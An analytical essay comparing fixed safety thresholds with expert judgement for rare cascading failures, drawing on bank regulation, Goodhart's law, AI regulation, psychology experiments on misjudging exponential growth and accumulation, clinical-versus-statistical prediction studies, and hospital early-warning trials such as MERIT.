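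Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with five indicators of a bank's health to random samples of small American banks and used it to predict failures among other banks. With samples of 100 banks, the model predicted worse than each indicator alone, and even worse than assuming the same chance of failure for every bank. With 1,000 banks, it predicted better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of a bank's cash and similar assets. In a separate simulation of asset prices, a simple model predicted better than the correct one until the sample exceeded about 400 years of daily data.

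Aikman and colleagues extended the study to 116 large banks, of which 42 failed, and again found that simple indicators often did better. They cautioned that the risk-weighted ratios from before the crisis used only the few broad risk categories of the 1988 Basel I agreement. The comparison therefore could not test banks' own models, which the later Basel II agreement allowed and which had thousands or even millions of estimated quantities.

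In their simulations of that kind of model, simple weights generally worked better for ordinary company loans. For the lowest-rated loans, losses exceeded capital much less often under the complex model, but it required two to three times as much capital. Adding a simple minimum to the model's estimates of default risk eliminated such shortfalls for all but the lowest-rated loans, and cut them by about a third for those. A model with a fixed minimum may therefore work better than the model or simple weights alone.

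All this compares simple rules with complex ones, so it does not show that rules are better than experts. Haldane and Madouros wanted more judgement, and proposed fewer but much more experienced supervisors working with a shorter rulebook. They acknowledged that few supervisors will have experienced a systemic crisis, because one may come only once or twice a century.

A simple rule still needs a threshold, and regulators chose a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. Haldane and Madouros later calculated that a minimum above 7% would have been needed to prevent the failures among the largest banks, and that about 4% would have minimised missed failures and false alarms combined.

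### When people manage the measurement

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. A low leverage ratio may be a good sign of danger while banks are free to choose their own. Once the law sets a minimum, a bank can replace safe assets with risky ones that pay more without changing its ratio.

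American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change* makes this objection on behalf of the Clearing House, a banking trade group. It argues that the ratio treats deposits at the central bank and loans to heavily indebted companies as equally risky, and that this affects what banks do. The group has an interest in looser limits, but the incentive the article describes is real.

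More detailed measurements do not necessarily solve the problem. According to the Bank of England's *Constraining discretion in bank regulation*, regulators believed that Basel I's broad categories had encouraged banks to move risk into assets with low weights. Basel II therefore let banks calculate weights with their own models. Haldane and Madouros thought the resulting complexity gave banks almost unlimited room to get round the rules. They preferred to give the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted ratio equal standing. A bank that buys riskier assets to exploit the leverage ratio then risks breaching the risk-weighted limit, while piling up assets with misleadingly low weights lowers its leverage ratio.

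Goodhart's law matters most when someone benefits from passing a test and can change the reading without reducing the danger. Hydrogen gas does not adapt to a 16% limit, but a team under pressure might move a sensor to get a lower reading. People can also distort expert judgement by choosing what to show the experts.

### Working right up to the line

A limit can also encourage risk without any deception. If the limit is 100, an operator who used to stop at 80 may see the remaining 20 as spare capacity. In the simulated power grid that Ren and colleagues studied, growing demand used up the room that the safety rule had created.

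A fixed limit that leads everyone to operate just below it could prevent many single failures but make the remaining ones spread further, because failures can propagate more readily when many parts are near their limits, even if none exceeds them. Stock exchanges that halt trading after prices fall by a set amount face a related risk, since traders may rush to sell before the halt.

One remedy is to set the threshold well below the dangerous level, but people may then treat the margin as waste and press for a higher limit. Another is to cap the load on the whole system as well as on each part. Vague standards avoid a sharp cutoff, but people who don't know where the limit is may stop far too early, or gamble that the experts will approve what they do.

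### Hazards that nobody foresaw

A rule can cover only the events that its writers thought to include. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), consider this a decisive objection to regulating AI mainly by bright-line rules. They argue that a regulator must know which designs and outcomes are acceptable to write such rules. AI systems have too many uses and change too quickly for a regulator to know this, and the companies know more about them than the regulator does. Fixed rules would therefore miss many harms and block useful inventions.

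For example, an AI system could comply with a ban on using race as an input and still discriminate, because it can learn patterns from postcodes that correlate with race. The ban could even make things worse by preventing developers from checking for the problem.

Coglianese and Crum prefer management-based regulation, which requires each company to look for the risks in its own systems, plan how to control them, monitor the results and keep revising the plan. Regulators or outside auditors then check the work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found that toxic air pollution fell in American states that required companies to plan for preventing it, and that foodborne illness declined after similar requirements for food producers.

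That evidence is encouraging, but it concerns harms that are frequent enough to measure. A factory's managers can check each year whether its emissions have fallen. A company planning against a rare cascade gets no such feedback, so it may have a poor plan for years without knowing it. Coglianese and Crum also suggest stricter oversight for AI tools that have already caused trouble, which would come too late if the first serious failure were a catastrophe.

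Human attention can also fail. One of Coglianese and Crum's own cases is the self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not classify her correctly. The person employed to take over was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum think an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night, which is plausible but impossible to verify.

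They do not reject rules altogether. A law might require chatbots to give details of a crisis line when someone asks for instructions for self-harm, and an AI braking system can be given the same test as any other brake. They also accept that some companies will merely "go through the motions" of managing risk unless someone audits them. Their argument is therefore strongest against relying on rules alone, and much weaker against combining a few fixed limits for known dangers with people who look for new dangers and have the power to stop the system.

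### A small model of pressure

Experts usually have more information than a single gauge provides, but they may be under pressure to give a convenient answer. Holden Karnofsky, for instance, has described pressure inside Anthropic. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much pressure it takes to cancel the experts' advantage.

Suppose a rule relies on a reading of the hazard that is right on average and has a standard deviation of 3. Experts see more, so their estimates have a standard deviation of only 2, but pressure makes those estimates too low by b on average. Mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, so it is 9 for the rule and 4 + b² for the experts. Judgement is therefore more accurate only when b is below √5, or about 2.2.

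Mean squared error weights underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally, but for safety, the difference between misses and false alarms matters more. The table assumes that errors are normally distributed and that both methods stop the system when the estimated hazard exceeds the same limit. The dangerous system is 4 units above that limit and the safe one 4 units below.

| | Mean squared error | Chance of missing the dangerous system | Chance of stopping the safe system |
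|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 9 | 9% | 9% |
| Experts, b = 0 | 4 | 2% | 2% |
| Experts, b = 1 | 5 | 7% | 0.6% |
| Experts, b = 2 | 8 | 16% | 0.1% |
| Experts, b = 3 | 13 | 31% | 0.02% |

When b is 2, the experts still have the lower mean squared error, but they miss the dangerous system almost twice as often as the rule does. They miss it less often than the rule only when b is below about 1.3. They also stop the safe system less often as the pressure grows, so their colleagues may think their judgement is improving.

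The model leaves out several things that could change the result. It assumes the rule has no bias, but gaming could make a real reading too low. If gaming lowered the reading by 2, the experts would have the smaller mean squared error until b reached 3. The model also ignores pressure on whoever sets the threshold and hazards that the gauge cannot detect. It treats b as fixed, although pressure probably grows with how much would be lost by stopping. If everyone knew b, they could add it back.

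Adding experts reduces only the errors they do not share. Averaging four independent estimates would cut the standard deviation from 2 to 1, but if all four experts worked under the same pressure, the bias b would stay the same. If b exceeded 3, even a panel large enough to eliminate random error would have a larger mean squared error than the rule.

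## Experiments on how people judge spreading failures

Experts can share a bias even when nobody is pressing them for a convenient answer, because some problems mislead most people in the same direction. Psychologists have studied several such problems that resemble parts of a cascade, but failures spread in only two of the six tasks below.

| Task | What it shares with a cascade | Do failures spread? |
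|---|---|---|
| Judging a list of reasons why a car won't start | Many routes to one failure | No |
| Betting on a series of draws | Several steps that must all happen | No |
| Extending a growing series of numbers | Growth in proportion to what is already there | No |
| Working out when a shop is fullest | A backlog that builds up | No |
| Running a supply chain | Delays, and shortages that one firm passes to the next | Yes |
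| Governing a simulated community | Side effects that cause further trouble | Yes |

### Causes missing from a list

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can fail. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, described an experiment from 1978 in which they showed people a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief, and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

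Some groups saw a tree with three branches missing. Anyone who noticed the gap should have added the missing branches' share to "other". The table compares the share these groups gave to "other" with the combined share that people who saw the full tree gave to "other" and those three branches.

| Group | Missing branches | Share put under "other" | Share expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
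| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. In a second study, those who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start at all, so an incomplete list can make a system look safer than it is.

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the gap as the students. But the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same tree. With only 13 mechanics judging the full tree and 16 the shortened one, the difference could be chance. However, a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate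 and less biased, though they still did not adjust completely.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, tested three explanations for the error: missing causes are hard to bring to mind, the categories are ambiguous, and people find the tree credible. If credibility were the main reason, the participants would not have been so unreasonable, because someone who gets a diagram from a researcher may fairly assume that it includes the main causes. A note on how the researcher chose those causes might then remove much of the error.

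This experiment is evidence against fixed rules as much as against judgement, because people who use a checklist may not notice what its writers left out. Slovic and colleagues include shared causes of failure among the things experts overlook. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, for example, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together.

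### Several steps in a row

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the chance of the whole series to be too close to the chance of each event in it. They therefore overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

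Drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red has a 50% chance. Drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time, has a 48% chance, but it looks like the better gamble because 90% is so high.

The same error makes a long procedure look too reliable. If a procedure has 20 independent steps and each works 99% of the time, all 20 work in about 82% of attempts (0.99²⁰). A manager who keeps the 99% figure in mind will expect far fewer failures than the actual 18%.

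With cascades, the error could lead the same people to overestimate the risk of one vivid scenario and underestimate the combined risk of many. Suppose a blackout requires five events in a row, each with a 50% chance. The whole sequence has about a 3% chance, but a panel that hears it described step by step may think it much more likely. If there are 100 such independent sequences, the chance that at least one happens is about 96%, which the panel may well underestimate.

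Anyone could calculate the right answer for Bar-Hillel's gambles, but the same calculation would give the wrong answer for a real cascade, because its steps are not independent.

### Growth that feeds on itself

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend series of numbers that grew exponentially. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants estimated less than half the correct value, and two-thirds estimated less than a tenth.

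Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, explain the pattern with a simple model. If a series really grows by a factor of eᵇ at each step, people continue it as though the factor were

α × e^(βb)

where α is usually close to 1. For most people β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, so they took in only a small part of the growth rate. One of their series runs 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975, with b equal to 1. The correct forecast for 1980 is 22,026. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, the model gives about 400.

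A cascade grows in this way at first if its propagation rate is above 1. At a rate of 1.5, the fifth generation has about 8 failures and the twentieth about 3,300. Someone who watched the first five generations and made the typical error would expect about 26 in the twentieth. The comparison holds only while plenty of parts are left to fail. None of these experiments tested whether people can tell a propagation rate of 0.9 from one of 0.95.

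The 1975 experiment has become controversial. Scientists cited it widely during the COVID-19 pandemic as evidence that people cannot understand exponential growth. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, presented this as a case of flawed research that may have become self-fulfilling. However, later experiments also support the basic finding. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people, who extended straight-line trends accurately but often underestimated exponential ones. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports the same error in 122 people tested during the pandemic, when the news was full of rising curves.

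Having more data does not help people extrapolate an exponential series, as the title of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* indicates. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants greatly overestimated their own accuracy, even though they were paid for good answers. Such overconfidence is a problem for any arrangement in which experts ask for help only when they feel unsure.

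### Backlogs that outlast the surge

A backlog grows whenever more comes in than goes out, even if the inflow is falling. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, tested whether people can apply this idea. They gave 173 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for 30 minutes. All the students had taken calculus, and 71% had a degree in science, engineering or mathematics.

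Almost all the students could read the graph. 96% correctly identified the minute when the most people entered the store, and 95% the minute when the most people left. But only 44% could say when the most people were in the store, and 31% when the fewest were. Finding the peak required no arithmetic. The store fills while the entering line is above the leaving line, so it is fullest where the lines cross, at minute 13. The most common wrong answer, given by 29% of the students, was minute 8, when the gap between the lines was widest. These students assumed that the number of people in the store followed the same pattern as the flow.

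Cronin and colleagues then tried to eliminate the error. They cut the data from 30 minutes to 12 in one version of the task, and in others they tested the effect of familiar settings, different displays and motivation. Performance remained poor, which suggests that people struggle with the idea of accumulation rather than with reading graphs.

This error matters for overloaded computer services. Suppose a server that can handle 40 requests a second receives 50 a second for ten minutes, building up a backlog of 6,000. If requests then fall to 38 a second, the backlog shrinks by only 2 a second and takes another 50 minutes to clear. An operator who assumes the backlog rises and falls with incoming requests would announce a recovery 50 minutes too early. In a retry storm, the backlog may never clear.

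### Delays and side effects

The beer distribution game adds delays and other people. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next firm up the chain, waits for the delivery, and tries to keep costs low without running out. A shortage at one firm can cause shortages at the firms it supplies, which is a real cascade, although the only losses are financial.

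Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, found that players' stocks swung widely up and down. A simple rule described their orders well:

orders = expected sales + a × (desired stock − actual stock) + b × (desired deliveries on the way − actual deliveries on the way)

Players paid too little attention to orders they had placed but not yet received. Suppose a shop is 10 cases short, deliveries take four weeks, and the manager orders the missing 10 cases again every week. When the first delivery fills the shelf, 30 unwanted cases are still on the way. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner whenever the waiter passes, because the first one has not arrived. Retry storms arise in the same way, when computers resend requests that have not yet been answered.

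In the 1989 journal version, the average team's costs were about ten times those of a well-tuned version of the same ordering rule. The players included company executives as well as students. Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused. A team that draws that conclusion will try to forecast demand better when it should change how it orders.

In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player how likely each level of demand was and removed the usual business reasons for uneven orders. The swings in orders still grew from one firm to the next, so uncertainty about demand does not explain this growth.

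The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied side effects by letting people govern simulated communities. His book *The Logic of Failure* describes 12 participants who each ran Tanaland, an imaginary region of Africa, with almost unlimited power. Typically they improved medical care and the food supply, and conditions got better for some years, until the population outgrew the food supply and famine followed. In another simulation, 48 participants each acted as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen for ten simulated years. The more successful mayors asked more often why things happened and tested their ideas.

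These simulations are closer than the other tasks to the work of managing a complicated system, but their results are harder to interpret. Dörner's programs determined which policies would cause a famine, and another programmer might have written different rules. The good mayors may also have succeeded for some reason other than the questions they asked.

### Experienced staff

The usual objection to these experiments is that the participants were mostly students doing unfamiliar puzzles, and an engineer with twenty years on the same system might do much better. None of the experiments tested how working grid controllers or network engineers judge a spreading failure, so they cannot show directly whether such experience helps.

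The results for people with relevant experience are mixed. Knowledge reduced the fault-tree error but did not eliminate it, and executives played the beer game along with the students. Among people with medical training, neither age nor years of training predicted success on problems about accumulation. Slovic and colleagues also describe seven internationally known geotechnical engineers who predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. If their errors had been independent, the chance of that would have been 1 in 128, but they were all judging the same clay, so a single unexpected property could have misled them all.

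Professionals' work also differs from the laboratory tasks, which gave people everything they needed in one graph or list. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, describes the judgement that matters in safety assessment as informal inference from complex evidence, such as combining test results with knowledge of how a team built the product. Professionals may do better than the students because they have more information, or worse because they have to combine more of it.

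Engineers can also use tools that the experiments did not allow. Timmers and Wagenaar gave people 30 seconds for each series and told them not to apply mathematical rules, whereas a planner at work would put the figures into a spreadsheet. This is a strong objection to applying the results to planning decisions, but a weaker one when a cascade leaves only minutes to act. A calculator also helps only people who know what to calculate. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* distinguishes arithmetic errors, which a calculator can fix, from conceptual errors, which it cannot.

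People who set a threshold in advance can make all the same errors, but they have time to run simulations and ask colleagues to check the calculations before anything goes wrong.

### Better formats

The way a growth problem is presented can greatly affect people's answers. Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the growth task by giving 35 students series that shrank. For instance, a series can show square miles per person instead of people per square mile. The typical student's β rose from about 0.2 to between 0.5 and 0.7, and the best quarter of the students gave roughly correct answers. Students did better still when they had to estimate the year in which the series would reach a certain level. The correct answer was always 1980, and even the weaker students answered 1980 to 1982.

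*Intuition and exponential growth* tested another change of format by giving some people an epidemic's daily growth rate and others its doubling time. The table shows their median answers.

| Question | Correct answer | Median answer from growth rate | Median answer from doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
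| Cases avoided by slowing the faster spread to the slower | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

Doubling times improved answers to all three questions, but the typical answer to the last was still less than a tenth of the true figure. That question is the closest to safety work on cascades, where a main aim is to slow their spread. People who undervalue slower spread may refuse to pay for measures well worth the cost.

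Some chart formats replace one error with another. A logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, turns exponential growth into a straight line. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, it brought some of the forecasts close to the correct values. But in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, people misread the small marks on the logarithmic scale. On one question, they overestimated growth with the logarithmic scale and underestimated it with the ordinary one. The ordinary scale was much easier to read, with about 90% correct on questions that only asked for a description, but about 40% of people still went wrong when comparing future growth. A control room might therefore need both scales.

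Natural frequencies, which are counts of cases rather than percentages, can help with probability problems. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people updated probabilities correctly much more often when given numbers in this form. For the 20-step procedure, an engineer could tell managers that about 180 out of 1,000 attempts will have at least one failed step. The managers then don't have to do the multiplication themselves, but someone still has to do it correctly.

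### Practice with feedback

People may also judge better when they learn from experience than when they read a description. An article from the Association for Psychological Science contrasts two ways of studying how people update probabilities. In one, people see poker chips drawn one at a time from a bag that is either 70% red or 70% blue, and after each chip they revise their estimate of whether the bag is mostly red or mostly blue. They repeat this many times with different samples. In the other, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used, people read a description of the problem. Conclusions about human judgement may therefore depend partly on whether participants had a chance to practise.

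Fu and Gonzalez ran two experiments in which people played the beer game repeatedly, and their performance improved significantly. This is good evidence that people can manage delays with practice. The poor results of first-time players look more like a lack of training than a fixed limit.

But the players could start again after every disaster, and they soon saw what their orders had done. A grid controller may never see a large blackout. Kahneman and Gary Klein, who studied when to trust expert intuition, thought that real skill requires both regular patterns and the chance to learn them through practice. Limited experience can also mislead people. In a passage that Slovic and colleagues quote, the geographer Robert Kates observed that people on flood plains seem to treat the recent floods they have experienced as the largest they need to worry about.

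A simulator can supply the large failures missing from trainees' experience, and vary them so that trainees do not merely memorise one sequence. But if the programmer leaves out a kind of failure, trainees get no practice with it, which puts them in much the same position as the mechanics with the shortened fault tree.

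## Trials that compare fixed criteria with expert judgement

Since the 1950s, researchers have had experts and formulas predict what will happen to the same real people, then checked which predictions were more accurate. These studies test how well professionals judge their own cases, which laboratory puzzles can't do. Other researchers have randomised hospitals or wards to different alarm systems and counted the deaths.

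### The same facts, combined in two ways

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions made by formulas with those made by experts, mostly clinical psychologists. The outcomes ranged from success at university to violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the experts had.

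In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with expert judgement. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 of them, the two were about equal in 65, and the experts were clearly more accurate in 8. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* correctly describes formulas as almost always equal or superior to experts, but this includes the 65 studies in which trusting the experts would have lost no accuracy. Grove's team also included only predictions about people, so none of the 136 studies concerns a machine or a network.

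Experts may do worse with more information because, as Dawes (1979) argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, they are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, graded several features of each and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' grades for the individual features did.

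The formula doesn't even need carefully chosen weights. Dawes put each measurement on a common scale, set so that a higher value always predicted the outcome, and added them up with equal weights. The table shows how closely each method's predictions matched the outcomes, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

| What they predicted | People | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past cases, tested on new ones |
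|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' first-year grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Teachers' later ratings of graduate students, judged by an admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights did better than equal ones only for the psychiatric patients, where there were 861 cases and 11 test scores, or about 78 cases per score. The studies of grades had only 90 students and 10 measurements, or 9 students per measurement, which is below the minimum of 15 to 20 that Dawes gave for fitting weights. The judges in the two studies of grades were students, so those results provide little evidence about experts.

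Inconsistency explains much of the experts' disadvantage. In the psychiatric study, Lewis Goldberg worked out how much weight each of 29 clinicians gave to each test score, then used those weights to build a formula for each clinician. In 26 of the 29 cases, the formula was more accurate than the clinician it was based on. Each formula used no information the clinician lacked, but it always produced the same result from the same scores.

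These results are useful for rare cascades because equal weights require no record of past disasters. Engineers would only have to choose the measurements and know which direction is dangerous for each. However, that direction must stay the same regardless of the other measurements, and for some measurements in a cascade it doesn't. For example, disconnecting an overloaded power line makes the grid safer if the neighbouring lines have spare capacity, but more dangerous if they don't.

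Critics also objected that a correlation does not account for some mistakes being more harmful than others. Dawes replied that most such decisions involve choosing the best from a set, such as the best applicants, so ranking them correctly is what matters. That reply is weaker when the decision is whether one system may run, because there is nothing to rank it against and missing a danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

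### The broken leg

Meehl also considered when an expert should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, because the professor nearly always does. A colleague who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. No list of measurements can include every fact of this kind.

People find too many "broken legs", or facts that seem to justify overriding a formula. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and in 10 of its 200 errors an expert knows a decisive fact that the formula does not include. Reversing only those 10 predictions would raise the number of correct predictions to 810. But if the expert also reverses 100 others for reasons that merely seem decisive, and the formula was right in 80 of those, the number falls to 750.

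Evidence from hiring suggests that overruling a fixed criterion can worsen results. The economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that used a test to rank job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's ranking ended up with workers who left sooner, even though the managers had met the applicants and could have noticed important facts that the test missed. These were routine service jobs, though, and an engineer may have better reasons for overruling a gauge.

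People can also reject a formula for its obvious mistakes even when it performs better than they do. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, tried Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis. According to Dawes, the hospital dropped it because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who made fewer.

Most of this evidence concerns overrides in both directions. Under a one-way override, a mistaken broken leg can cause only a false alarm.

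### When experience becomes skill

Kahneman had spent a career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Despite their opposing views, they agreed that intuition can be trusted only when the situation has regular patterns and the expert has practised with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is right.

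Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it, but could not at first explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and found a set of warning signs. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. But interviews about remembered cases tend to yield successes, so they do not show how often the nurses suspected an infection in a healthy baby.

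Rare cascades meet the first condition only partly. Their first steps follow well-understood physics, so an engineer can learn to recognise an overloaded line or a leaking seal. The cues to how far the failure will spread are much weaker. In the branching model, for example, everyday faults look much the same at propagation rates of 0.9 and 0.95.

The second condition is almost entirely unmet, because hardly anyone sees enough large cascades to learn from them. Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would get typhoid, but who was spreading the disease by feeling each patient's tongue without washing between patients. Managers who approve a risky system many times without disaster may likewise become more confident in a skill they don't have.

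Experts can therefore be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. A grid controller may handle everyday overloads well and still have no basis for predicting a blackout across several states. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters whose years of fighting ordinary fires had not prepared them for a skyscraper where the structural supports had lost their heat shielding.

Expertise includes recognising when a situation is unfamiliar, and Kahneman and Klein thought that engineers and weather forecasters usually know where their competence ends. A controller who can't say how far a fault will spread may still notice that something is wrong. Noticing this is enough to justify stopping the system, but not overruling a limit.

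Statistical formulas have strict requirements too. Kahneman and Klein list a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Large cascades rarely provide the last two, though this matters less for a limit based on physical tests, like NASA's for hydrogen. Automatic limits also help where a danger is easy to recognise but somebody has to watch for it all day, since people's attention lapses.

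### Three ways to raise an alarm on a ward

Hospital wards are the best-tested analogue of cascading failure. Organ failures compound. Low blood pressure can damage the kidneys, for example, and failing kidneys let fluid build up, which strains the heart and lungs. Staff must decide when to call for help, and they often have hours to do so.

The simplest alarm is a single-value criterion, under which staff call an emergency team when any one reading passes a fixed threshold. One Australian set of criteria included a pulse below 40 or above 140, systolic blood pressure below 90, and a breathing rate below 5 or above 36 breaths a minute.

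An early-warning score instead gives points for each abnormal reading and adds them up. NEWS2, the British version, is standard for adults across NHS England. A patient who takes 22 breaths a minute (2 points) and has an oxygen level of 94%, a systolic pressure of 105 and a pulse of 95 (1 point each) scores 5, which calls for an urgent review, even though none of these readings crosses an Australian limit. The score can identify a patient who is slightly unwell in several ways, just as a limit on the average load of a grid can reveal a danger that limits on single lines would not.

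Scores of this kind also depend on judgement. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) reports that experts chose NEWS2's measurements and points from clinical experience, and that the score produces many false positives. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* (2026) reports that common scores often detect fewer than a quarter of the events they are meant to predict. They rank a patient who is about to deteriorate above one who isn't 62% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

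It is unclear whether adding up points is better than using single limits. In *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration*, Gazmuri, Bieber and colleagues found that single signs did better than NEWS, the earlier version of the British score. They attributed this partly to a lower threshold for calling for help. Under any system, a lower threshold catches more deteriorating patients but also causes more false alarms, so the result doesn't show which type of rule is better.

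A third criterion tells staff to call if they are seriously worried, even when every reading is normal. This is a one-way override, since a lack of worry cannot cancel a call. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* cites evidence that a nurse's concern is a valid reason to act before the vital signs change. A nurse may notice that a patient has gone pale or become slightly confused, and many scores leave out these broken-leg facts.

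### The MERIT trial

The largest early test of such criteria was MERIT, which *The Lancet* published in 2005. Researchers randomised 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve introduced medical emergency teams, which any member of staff could call if a patient met one of the single-value criteria above, showed one of a few other warning signs or seriously worried them. The other 11 kept their existing cardiac arrest teams. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes the timetable of two months of baseline measurement, four months of training and six months with the teams in operation.

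| Events per 1,000 admissions | Usual arrangements | Emergency teams | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three events below | 5.86 | 5.31 | 0.64 |
| Cardiac arrests | 1.64 | 1.31 | 0.74 |
| Unplanned admissions to intensive care | 4.68 | 4.19 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected deaths | 1.18 | 1.06 | 0.75 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between the hospitals, the odds ratio for the combined outcome was 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.16). The teams could therefore have reduced the odds of these events by up to 17% or raised them by up to 16%. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* notes that the trial had too little statistical power because it included only 23 hospitals, which varied a great deal.

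Staff often did not follow the criteria, which is one reason for the result. The team had visited only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. Hospitals with teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 elsewhere. The surgical study took place in a single hospital that had spent 12 months preparing its staff. That hospital made 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients, and fewer of its patients died in the long term. A fixed rule can end up depending on judgement if staff decide each time whether to follow it.

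The combined outcome is also a poor measure of how well an alarm works. About 80% of patients who had any of the three events had an unplanned admission to intensive care. An effective alarm may increase those admissions by finding sick patients sooner, and each one would have counted as a failure in MERIT. But deaths and cardiac arrests did not differ significantly either, so this flaw can't fully explain the result.

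MERIT did not directly compare fixed criteria with judgement. The emergency-team hospitals had fixed limits, a new team, and a rule that staff could call the team if they were worried about a patient. The other hospitals relied on their usual mixture of criteria and judgement. If the emergency-team hospitals had done better, the trial could not have shown whether the limits, the team or the rule about worry had helped.

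The MERIT trial showed that a before-and-after study without a control group could credit rapid response teams with a general improvement. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* describes one hospital where unexpected deaths fell from 3.77 to 2.05 per 1,000 admissions after it introduced a team, and another where inpatient deaths fell by 25%. In MERIT, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths also fell over time in all the hospitals taken together, but the hospitals with teams did not do significantly better than the rest.

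In the 2026 review *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, the apparent reduction in deaths with early-warning scores came from uncontrolled before-and-after studies. The one cluster-randomised trial provided no evidence of a reduction.

*The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* describes a more encouraging randomised trial, in which a nurse-led service supported ward staff around the clock. Fewer patients died in hospital with the service (odds ratio 0.52, confidence interval 0.32 to 0.85). The trial took place in one British hospital, and the service offered education and practical help as well as a way of raising the alarm.

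### An alarm that reads nurses' behaviour

CONCERN, an alarm system developed by researchers at Columbia University and other American institutions, uses nurses' behaviour to detect when they are worried about a patient. Worried nurses check a patient more often and at unusual times, and each check leaves a time stamp in the electronic record. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* (2025), a machine-learning model turns these patterns into an hourly risk score, which the whole care team can see. The system can pick up a vague worry without the nurse having to justify it to a doctor.

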